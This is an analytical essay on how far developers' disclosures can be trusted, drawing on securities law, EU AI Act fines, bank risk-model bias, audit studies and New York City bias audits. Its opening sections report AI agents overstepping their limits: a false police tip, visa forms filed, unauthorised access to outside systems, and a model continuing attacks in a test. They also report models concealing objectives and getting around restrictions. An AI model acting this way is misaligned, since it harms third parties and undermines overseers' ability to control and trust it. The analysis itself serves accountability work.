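One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it filled in the form as if it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators.

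CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip and two days before the report. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026). The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Slow detection may show weak monitoring, while slow reporting would show reluctance or a slow internal process, so the two call for different remedies.

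Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, saying that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. The first reason is convincing for the server flaw but less so for a public tip form. Outside sources identified some of the organisations. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identified one as the US State Department, which received 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

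Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for a tip that nobody acted on, but the developer is judging harm to someone else. The police stressed that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. A careful reader would record the event as reported and treat the assessment of its impact as a separate claim.

A counter-account of these events looks like this:

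| Event in 2026 | Who first discovered it, as far as is public | The developer's own documents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | Reported on 21 July |
| Misuse of Artifactory, May and early July | OpenAI | Absent in July, reported in the technical report |
| Access to accounts on other services | OpenAI | Absent on 21 July; on 28 July, reported for the incident and softened for other evaluations |
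| Claude's access to three organisations, April to July | Anthropic or one of the organisations | Reported on 30 July |
| Claude's access to a fourth organisation, January | Anthropic | Absent on 30 July, reported on 9 September |
| Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in an AISI test | AISI | Outside the stated scope on 9 September, reported later |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic | Reported on 9 October without the name |
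| Visa forms, May and August | Anthropic | Reported on 9 October without the name |

All eight events eventually appeared in the developers' documents, a much better record than that of the oil and mining companies. But the comparison is biased in the developers' favor, because most of the events in this table are public through a developer's own disclosure, whereas Boiral's team could list spills and lawsuits that journalists had found independently. An outsider who relied on independent discoveries would have had only two or three events to list.

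### What the Commission asked

Regulators can request information that outsiders can't find. The German news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) says that the European Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic by 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says that the AI Office made the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

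In November, the Commission asked for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These questions match the kinds of omission fairly closely. The phrase "a few accounts" does not specify how many. A company may have reported an incident in full without saying whether it affected anyone in Europe. The companies had already published part of an answer to the third question. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, describes a new program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says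 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

A regulator's question does not prove that a company hid anything. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to these incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Whatever the Commission decides, the replies may stay confidential.

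### Why open developers can look worse

Anthropic searched its own records, told the people affected and published the results. It also released a transcript, described in its September assessment, in which Mythos 5 kept attacking after researchers had edited the scenario to make it clearer that the target was real. A developer that only wanted to persuade readers would have had little reason to publish that. Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) was one of the headlines that followed Anthropic's October report. The headline has some basis, since one of the actions was running commands on a server through a flaw, but a developer that had never searched its records would not have received such a headline.

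Suppose two developers each have ten incidents, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering each incident that a developer doesn't disclose. The first developer searches its logs and publishes all ten. The second publishes nothing. A counter-account will list ten incidents for the first developer and, on average, one for the second. Outsiders have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of discovering none of the second developer's incidents, in which case its record looks perfect.

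Counting reported incidents makes a developer that discloses every known incident look worse than one that discloses none. The share of known incidents that a developer reported is a better measure, since it would be 100% for the first developer and zero for the second. But this share can't be calculated if outsiders have discovered nothing. The reader then has to judge the developer's silence, which is weak evidence of trouble if the developer may never have looked for incidents.

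It is better to compare how hard developers looked for incidents. Anthropic gave the number of transcripts it searched, explained how it searched them and corrected its first count, which was wrong. Another developer that runs similar agents and has announced no incidents could publish the same details about its search. If it reports that it checked 100 million transcripts and found nothing, an inspector could test that claim. If it has published neither incidents nor details of a search, the absence of reported incidents shows very little about how its agents behave.

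## Who the document is written for

A developer that finds a bad figure in its own logs will decide whether to publish it partly based on who will read it. Companies write for investors, officials who examine them, business customers and the public. These readers can offer a company different things and punish false statements in different ways, so its documents about one system can differ a good deal even if all of them are true.

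### Investors

Investors offer money, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from them when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company that raises money with false statements may face shareholder lawsuits, criminal prosecution and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Buyers in a first public offering are especially well protected, because they can generally recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

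However, the false statement has to be material. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts follow *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and weigh how likely the event is against how large it would be. A 2% chance of an accident that would cost a company $50 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, so the risk may well be material even though the accident will probably never happen. Because the test is based on what matters to investors, an error that harms thousands of job applicants but costs the company almost nothing may not be material.

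Courts also dismiss claims over vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Statements about compliance can count as puffery. The health insurer Cigna told investors it had policies and procedures to comply with applicable rules, and regulators later sanctioned it for serious violations. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court found these statements too generic to support the shareholders' lawsuit. "We have processes in place to comply with the AI Act" is very similar, and readers should give it about as little weight.

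In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company's sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer.

A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, protects a company's forecasts and plans from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They are also protected if investors can't show that the company knew they were false. The protection doesn't stop the SEC from suing, and it doesn't apply to an initial public offering, where companies have to rely on a similar doctrine that judges developed.

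These rules explain much of the style of investor documents, with their long lists of things that "may" or "could" happen. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), an appeals court let a lawsuit go ahead because Google's parent company had allegedly presented security failures as only a possibility after it had found one. A careful company therefore has a strong reason to write that a problem "has" occurred once it does, so "has" is the word to look for.

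### Enforcement over false AI claims

The SEC has brought several cases against companies that exaggerated their AI. Most of the details below come from Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by a law firm that defends companies in such cases.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities found or allege | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | It did not have the technology | $225,000 penalty |
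| Global Predictions, 2024 | To be the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claims were false and misleading | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, 2024 | Software that had checked hundreds of millions of rows of data for advertising fraud | The company had analysed no actual data | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
| Presto, 2025 | Automated ordering at restaurant drive-throughs | Another company owned the speech technology, and people did much of the work | Settled without a penalty |
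| Nate, 2025 | An app that made purchases "without human intervention", with a success rate of 93% to 97% | Contractors placed the orders, and the automation rate was "effectively zero" | Founder pleaded not guilty; case pending in June 2026 |

Presto was the first public company in such a case, according to the consultancy StoneTurn. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly raised more than $40 million, and Quinn Emanuel describes his case as the first of the AI cases to head for trial instead of a settlement. A trial would help clarify the legal limits, since companies that settle usually neither admit nor deny the SEC's findings. In April 2026, prosecutors indicted officers of another company selling AI-driven automation, but mainly over its finances.

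The penalties for companies have been small. Delphia paid $225,000 for statements it made over four years. The trade publication PLANADVISER reports that the SEC's examiners noticed the problem in 2021 and that Delphia did not adequately correct its disclosures until 2023. A prison sentence is a much stronger deterrent, but Kubient's chief executive got one for making up results, which is easier to prove than a biased choice of tests.

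All five cases were about whether the AI existed or could do its job. None involved a claim that a system was safe or lawful, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to a developer that exaggerated its safety testing.

The chance of being caught may also have changed. The SEC filed 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 financial year and 348 in 2026, a fall of 40%, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The firm, which like other law firms has clients to defend, argues that the risk has not fallen. The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

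### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the document that US companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. Its risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), and takes up 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The length shows little about candour, because a company is harder to sue over something it has warned about.

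*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told them that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It added that, because it must compete at the frontier, its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

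Anthropic's public message about safety is in places more confident than these warnings, but it does not contradict them. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes its legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Ortutay notes that it also wins business customers partly by stressing how seriously it takes safety. Nolan points out that Anthropic and its chief executive have long spoken openly about the dangers of AI, so an investor who followed the company would have recognised most of the list.

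The warning about measurement adds the most to Anthropic's system cards. In the cards, Anthropic reports how well aligned a model appeared in its tests, while in the filing it tells investors that such tests may become less reliable. Both can be true. The warning was more than a legal precaution, since the Mythos 5.2 card two weeks later showed that the model's suspicion of being tested often influenced its choices.

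In the filing, Anthropic described things that had happened as well as things that could. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Mills, one of them found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. The incidents were already public, but an investor who had missed the news could learn about them from the filing.

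Commentators disagree about the filing's tone. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a blogger on AI, argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it covers the risks to everyone else only briefly. The law explains much of that gap, because it requires a company to tell investors about a catastrophe only insofar as it might hurt the business, though Anthropic could have said more than the law required.

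Filing a document with a regulator also doesn't mean the regulator has approved it. Anthropic had to print a notice on the cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the text.

### Examiners

An examiner, such as a national authority or the AI Office, can let a company keep selling its system, so the company wants to give answers that end the inquiry. Vague wording only delays this, because an examiner can ask follow-up questions, as the AI Office did in November. A company that wants to hide something is more likely to answer only the exact question. Documents for examiners are usually long and technical, with a section for each legal requirement.

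Article 99 of the AI Act lets national authorities fine a company for giving them or a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for the same offence, if they acted intentionally or negligently. Both rules cover only replies to requests, so neither applies to a false statement that a developer only posts on its website.

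The two articles create different incentives. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €1 billion has broken its duties for a high-risk system, for which the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €30 million. An authority asks a question, and an honest answer would reveal the breach. A misleading answer could add a fine of 1%, or €10 million, if the authority later discovers the truth. If authorities always imposed the maximum, an honest answer would cost the provider €30 million, while a misleading one would cost €40 million if discovered and nothing otherwise. The misleading answer would have the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery was below 75%.

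In practice, authorities have to consider whether the company cooperated and acted on purpose. If they fined the honest provider €10 million and the liar the full €40 million, honesty would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was above 25%. The reduction for admitting a breach may therefore matter more than the extra fine for lying. A provider of a general-purpose model faces the same 3% limit on fines for a breach and for a misleading reply, so a lie can at least expose it to a second fine as large as the first.

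### What banks told their supervisors

Economists have studied this kind of self-assessment at banks. A bank must hold capital, money from its shareholders, to absorb losses on its loans. International rules introduced in the 2000s let large banks use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate usually lowers the capital the bank needs, which saves it money. Supervisors approve the models and can inspect the files.

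Let x be a borrower's true risk and b the amount by which a bank shades its estimate, so that the bank reports r = x + b. An outsider who sees only r can't separate the two. But if two banks lend to the same borrower, subtracting one report from the other removes the true risk:

r₁ − r₂ = (x + b₁) − (x + b₂) = b₁ − b₂

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the risk estimates that different banks reported for US loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. This pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the loans' interest rates, which suggests that they contained less information about risk.

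When two banks disagreed about a borrower, the more optimistic one tended to be the one that was short of capital. Honest disagreement would not explain that pattern. But the comparison shows only differences between banks, so it would not detect a risk that every bank understated by the same amount.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared German banks' estimates of default rates with the actual rates. The estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Because German banks moved to the new rules in stages, the researchers could also compare loans made under the new rules with loans made under the old ones. Loans under the new rules defaulted more often, even though the banks had reported figures that let them hold less capital against those loans. A recession that hit all loans would not explain this difference.

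The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known about the extra risk even though they left it out of the estimate for the supervisor. This makes innocent error a less likely explanation.

An AI provider is in much the same position as these banks. It builds the test, knows the system better than any official, gains from a favourable result and answers to an authority that can demand its files. Supervision did not remove the banks' bias. The studies also suggest looking for bias where a small change in the estimate makes a big difference, as it does for a bank that is short of capital or a developer whose model is close to a threshold in its safety framework.

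The comparison works less well for measuring the bias. Defaults are common and clearly defined, and they show up within a year or so, whereas a safety test may concern a disaster that has never happened. Several banks lend to the same borrower, so their estimates can be compared, but usually only one developer tests a model before release. The nearest equivalent is an outsider measuring the same thing, as when the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI both measured how well GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning. Bank supervisors also had decades of experience with credit risk, while authorities under the AI Act are only starting.

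### Business customers

Business customers, who may build their own products on the system, want to know whether it will work and who will be responsible if it doesn't. Documents for them therefore tend to be specific about things that can be written into a contract and checked, such as how often the service may be unavailable or where the provider stores data. They are often less specific about safety.

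If a claim is false, the customer can cancel or sue. But the contract usually limits how much the customer can recover, and often states that nothing outside the contract counts as a promise. A sales page and a contract for the same system can therefore differ sharply. If the provider advertises 98% accuracy but promises no particular accuracy in the contract, it is unwilling to pay if the figure is wrong. This may be reasonable, because accuracy depends on the data the customer gives the system.

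The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can also act on advertising. One case listed on the website State of AI is that of Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when the actual figure was 53%. The Commission said the model was suited to academic writing and that the 53% came from a test on more general text. Workado had to accept monitoring of its future claims.

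The AI Act will make some of these documents more informative. Providers of high-risk systems will have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and what foreseeable circumstances could create risks. A customer that uses a system for a new, high-risk purpose can become legally responsible as its provider, so listing a forbidden use can be an honest warning, a way to shift responsibility, or both. Comparing the instructions with the provider's customer stories can help readers judge the motive. If the instructions rule out ranking job applicants but the website praises a customer for doing it, the provider probably wants to sell the system for that use without being responsible for it.

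### The public

The public gives a developer users, recruits and political goodwill. A developer that makes a false statement to the public can break consumer law or, in California, the rules on safety frameworks. But members of the public rarely have a contract with the developer, and most cannot demand documents. Texts written for the public are short and have more superlatives and fewer conditions. Simplifying often helps the reader, and a developer can do it honestly by linking each simple claim to the detailed version.

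A statement to the public can also reach investors. The truck maker Nikola paid $125 million after the SEC alleged that its founder had misled investors in tweets, media appearances and a video of a prototype that seemed to drive but was rolling downhill. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who might sue over a false statement in a system card if the shares fell when the truth came out. Its lawyers may therefore read future cards more closely. Readers can check the effect by comparing how many thresholds, sample sizes and failures Anthropic reports before and after the share sale.

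### Putting the documents side by side

*Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Depoers, Jeanjean and Jérôme, 2016) compares the emissions figures French companies gave to two kinds of reader: readers of the companies' own reports, and the large investors on whose behalf the Carbon Disclosure Project sends companies a questionnaire. The figures in the companies' own reports were lower on average.

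As in the bank study, subtracting one figure from the other cancels out the true value. The same company is reporting the same emissions to different readers, so the difference shows how it treated each reader, but not which figure is right. The difference can also have an innocent explanation. A company might include foreign subsidiaries in only one of the figures, and a reader who doesn't check would mistake a difference in scope for a lie.

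The same comparison can be made with an AI developer's documents:

1. Choose one question, such as how often a system makes a certain error.
2. Find every document in which the developer addresses it, and copy the exact words.
3. Check that the documents cover the same version, period and uses.
4. Look for a stated reason for any difference that remains.
5. If there is none, rely on the less flattering version until the developer explains.

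Here is an invented example for a CV-screening system, where the question is whether it treats women fairly:

| Reader | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| The public | "Fair hiring for everyone" |
| Customers | The customer must check the results for discrimination |
| Investors | "Our products have produced biased results and may do so again" |
| A national authority | In the latest test, women passed the screening 82% as often as equally qualified men |

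These statements could all be true. But a job applicant who saw only the first would know much less than one who also looked up the developer's public investor documents. Only the authority has the number, and it could ask why the developer advertises the system as fair for everyone.

Anthropic's documents show why the third step matters. In the share filing, according to Mills, Anthropic reported no evidence that the models in its cybersecurity incidents had tried to evade oversight. In its October report on unintended actions, it described Claude getting around restrictions. The two documents are compatible, because the October report covers other incidents and getting around a limit on a web tool is not necessarily an attempt to evade oversight. Still, it would be a mistake to apply the filing's reassurance to all of Claude's behaviour.

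Agreement between a developer's documents is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a developer that understates a problem to everyone will still be consistent. One legal department may also have approved the same paragraph for every reader.

### Does liability make statements more reliable?

In a simple model, the threat of punishment for lying can make companies' statements more trustworthy, as seems natural, but also vaguer, which is the usual objection to relying on that threat.

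Suppose a specific claim, such as "fewer than 1% of answers contain a serious error", would earn a developer €4 million more than a vague one. If the claim is false, there is a 20% chance that someone will find out, which would cost the developer €50 million. A false claim therefore costs €10 million on average, and the developer gains on average by making the claim if the chance that it is false is below 40%. If the penalty doubles, that limit falls to 20%.

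Suppose five developers' claims have a 10%, 15%, 30%, 35% and 60% chance of being false. With the lower penalty, the first four make the specific claim, and the average chance that it is false is 22.5%. With the higher penalty, only the first two make it, and the average falls to 12.5%. The remaining specific claims are more reliable, but three of the five developers are now vague, up from one. The two that changed their wording may be honest but unsure of their tests.

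There is some evidence that legal risk encourages companies to be vague. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to make sure their statements about AI are accurate, and to "take particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics". This is sound legal advice, but a nervous company could follow it by publishing fewer metrics. The Cigna decision could also encourage vagueness, since Cigna might have been in more trouble if it had described its compliance procedures in detail.

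The banks in the bank studies couldn't be vague, because they had to report exact numbers, but their numbers were still too low. It is hard to punish a bank for one estimate, because a borrower with a 1% risk of default may default and one with a 5% risk probably won't. Researchers found the bias only by comparing many loans. It is just as hard to punish a developer for its estimate of how often its model will fail until someone has counted enough failures.

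Liability works best when a document makes specific statements about past events and someone other than the author decides what it must cover. If an authority asks how many accounts a model broke into and the developer answers "a few", the AI Act allows a fine because the answer is incomplete. The developer can write "a few" on its own website at almost no risk.

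## What an outside check adds and when it fails

A penalty deters false statements only if someone is likely to detect them. Auditors and outside testers are supposed to do that before readers rely on the document. The value of their approval depends on how likely they would have been to find and report a problem if there had been one.

### Finding a problem and reporting it

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo turned this idea into a definition in 1981. Audit quality, as Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng quote her in *Measuring Audit Quality*, is the joint probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". In symbols:

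audit quality = P(finds the breach) × P(reports it, once found)

Whether an auditor finds a problem depends on competence and access, because an expert who sees only the files the client selected will miss things. Whether the auditor reports it depends on independence, because an auditor may stay quiet to keep the client.

Suppose one auditor finds 90% of breaches but reports only half of those it finds, and another finds half but reports 90% of those. Both report 45% of all breaches, but the first needs protection from its client, while the second needs better access or more skill.

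The definition also helps us calculate how likely a developer with a clean report is to be compliant. In the earlier invented case, 60 of 100 developers comply, and we assume here that auditors never raise false alarms. With an audit quality of 45%, all 60 compliant developers and 22 of the 40 others get a clean report, so a developer with one has a 73% chance of being compliant. If auditors found 90% of breaches and reported 90% of the ones they found, the chance would be 89%.

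Researchers do not all accept this definition, and *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is little agreement on any. A 2014 alternative defines higher audit quality as greater assurance that the financial reporting itself is good. It has the advantage of covering audits that work by making a company more careful before the auditor arrives. DeAngelo's definition is more useful for reading AI documents, because a developer can disclose facts about each factor, such as how many days the testers had and who paid them.

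### The Gujarat experiment

Auditor independence is hard to study because outsiders rarely learn what an auditor found but didn't report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem with a two-year experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules included serious safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480),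 while the researchers estimated the real cost at about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and picked about half at random for a new system, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
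2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

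An auditor who invented figures on ten separate visits would have had only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping every re-check.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

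The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The cuts came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where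 a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, if auditors were paid more but their work wasn't re-checked, a dishonest auditor could just keep the extra money. An AI developer that adopts only one of the four changes, such as letting someone else choose its tester, should therefore not expect the full effect.

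Parts of the design would also be harder to copy for AI. A college can measure the same chimney with the same instruments ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model by then. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know a client, as in financial auditing. Testers of AI models need similar time to learn, so rotating them often could make them more independent but less competent.

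### What audit inspections measure

Companies in the United States also choose and pay their financial auditors, but a regulator re-checks some of the work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of audits and records what it calls a Part I.A deficiency if the auditor did not gather enough suitable evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the latest rates for the six largest firms, which the board published in August 2026:

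| Firm | Inspected in 2023 | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined rate for the first four, known as the Big Four, fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. Smaller firms tend to do worse. The rate for all inspected firms was 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025.

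Inspection findings measure the audit process separately from the quality of the client's accounts, as the accounting researcher Aobdia points out. An auditor can skip a necessary test of a figure that happens to be right, so an 8% rate does not mean that 8% of the companies published wrong accounts. It also does not mean that 8% of all Big Four audits are deficient, because inspectors pick audits largely by risk. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a body that speaks for the audit profession, cautions that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm, a caution that applies to good results too.

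A rate can also fall because the inspector has become less demanding. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, raises this possibility in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and he puts the odds that chance explains EY's fall at 1 in 6,000. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer finds it plausible that the board dropped findings its staff had proposed, though he calls any explanation speculative because the process is confidential. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

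DeAngelo's formula also applies to inspectors. A published deficiency rate of 8% could result from inspectors finding and reporting every deficient audit when 8% of the inspected audits are deficient, or only 40% of them when 20% are deficient.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Outside checks also differ in how much work they involve. Assurance is an outside practitioner's formal conclusion on someone else's report, at a stated level of confidence. There are two usual levels. Suppose a developer reports that its system made serious errors in 2% of 10,000 cases last year:

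| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What the practitioner does | Mainly questions staff and looks for figures that seem odd | Also tests the company's controls and checks samples of the underlying records |
| In the example | Asks how staff counted errors and compares the 2% with earlier years | Also grades a sample of the cases again and checks whether anyone could have removed cases from the log |
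| How the conclusion reads | Nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong | In the practitioner's opinion, the report is correct in all material respects |

Readers can easily mistake a limited assurance conclusion for a statement that the report is right. Like a test that found no failures, the conclusion is only as informative as the search behind it. Reasonable assurance, the level used in an ordinary financial audit, still leaves some risk of error. At both levels, it matters which parts of the report the practitioner examined, because a company can buy assurance for a few chosen figures and print the conclusion at the back of a long document.

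ISSA 5000 is the international standard for assurance of sustainability reports. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued it in November 2024 for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, but practitioners may use it earlier. It covers both levels of assurance and works with different reporting standards. Practitioners need not be accountants, but they must follow ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as those for auditors. Before taking the job, they must establish that the criteria are suitable, including that they are precise enough for reasonably consistent judgements. A similar requirement for AI would exclude assurance on promises with an unstated limit, such as OpenAI's promise about monitoring.

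It is too early to know whether ISSA 5000 will make reports more accurate, and the evidence on older forms of assurance is mixed. Outside checks did not ensure that the energy and mining reports Boiral studied were complete. *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality* (Ballou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) linked assurance to more restatements, which are corrections of figures a company has already published. This suggests that practitioners do find errors in the numbers they examine. But companies in such studies usually choose whether to buy assurance, and those that do may be more careful to begin with. Overall, this evidence suggests that assurance is better at catching wrong figures than missing topics.

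### New York City's bias audits

Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, the provider of a hiring tool will check its own files. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has instead required a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor for certain automated tools that employers use to screen candidates. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online and notify candidates. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

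For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, for up to half an hour each, a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use "null compliance" to mean that the public cannot tell an employer that broke the law from one that had nothing to post.

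The employer also decides whether to publish the audit. Several auditors interviewed for a related study said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. A lawyer might well advise this, since a published low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, although auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market score lower than that. The pattern is consistent with selective publication, but the researchers could not prove it.

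A larger collection of posted audits shows less favourable results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered 44 reports covering 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so some employers do publish unfavourable numbers. The results from the two collections are closer than they seem, because one audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

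Gerchick and colleagues also found problems in how auditors produced the numbers. The law allows invented test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, an auditor used a random number generator for the applicants' scores, so no one could learn anything about the tool from them. The law also allows employers to pool their data, so an audit posted on one employer's website may include little or no data on that employer's own applicants.

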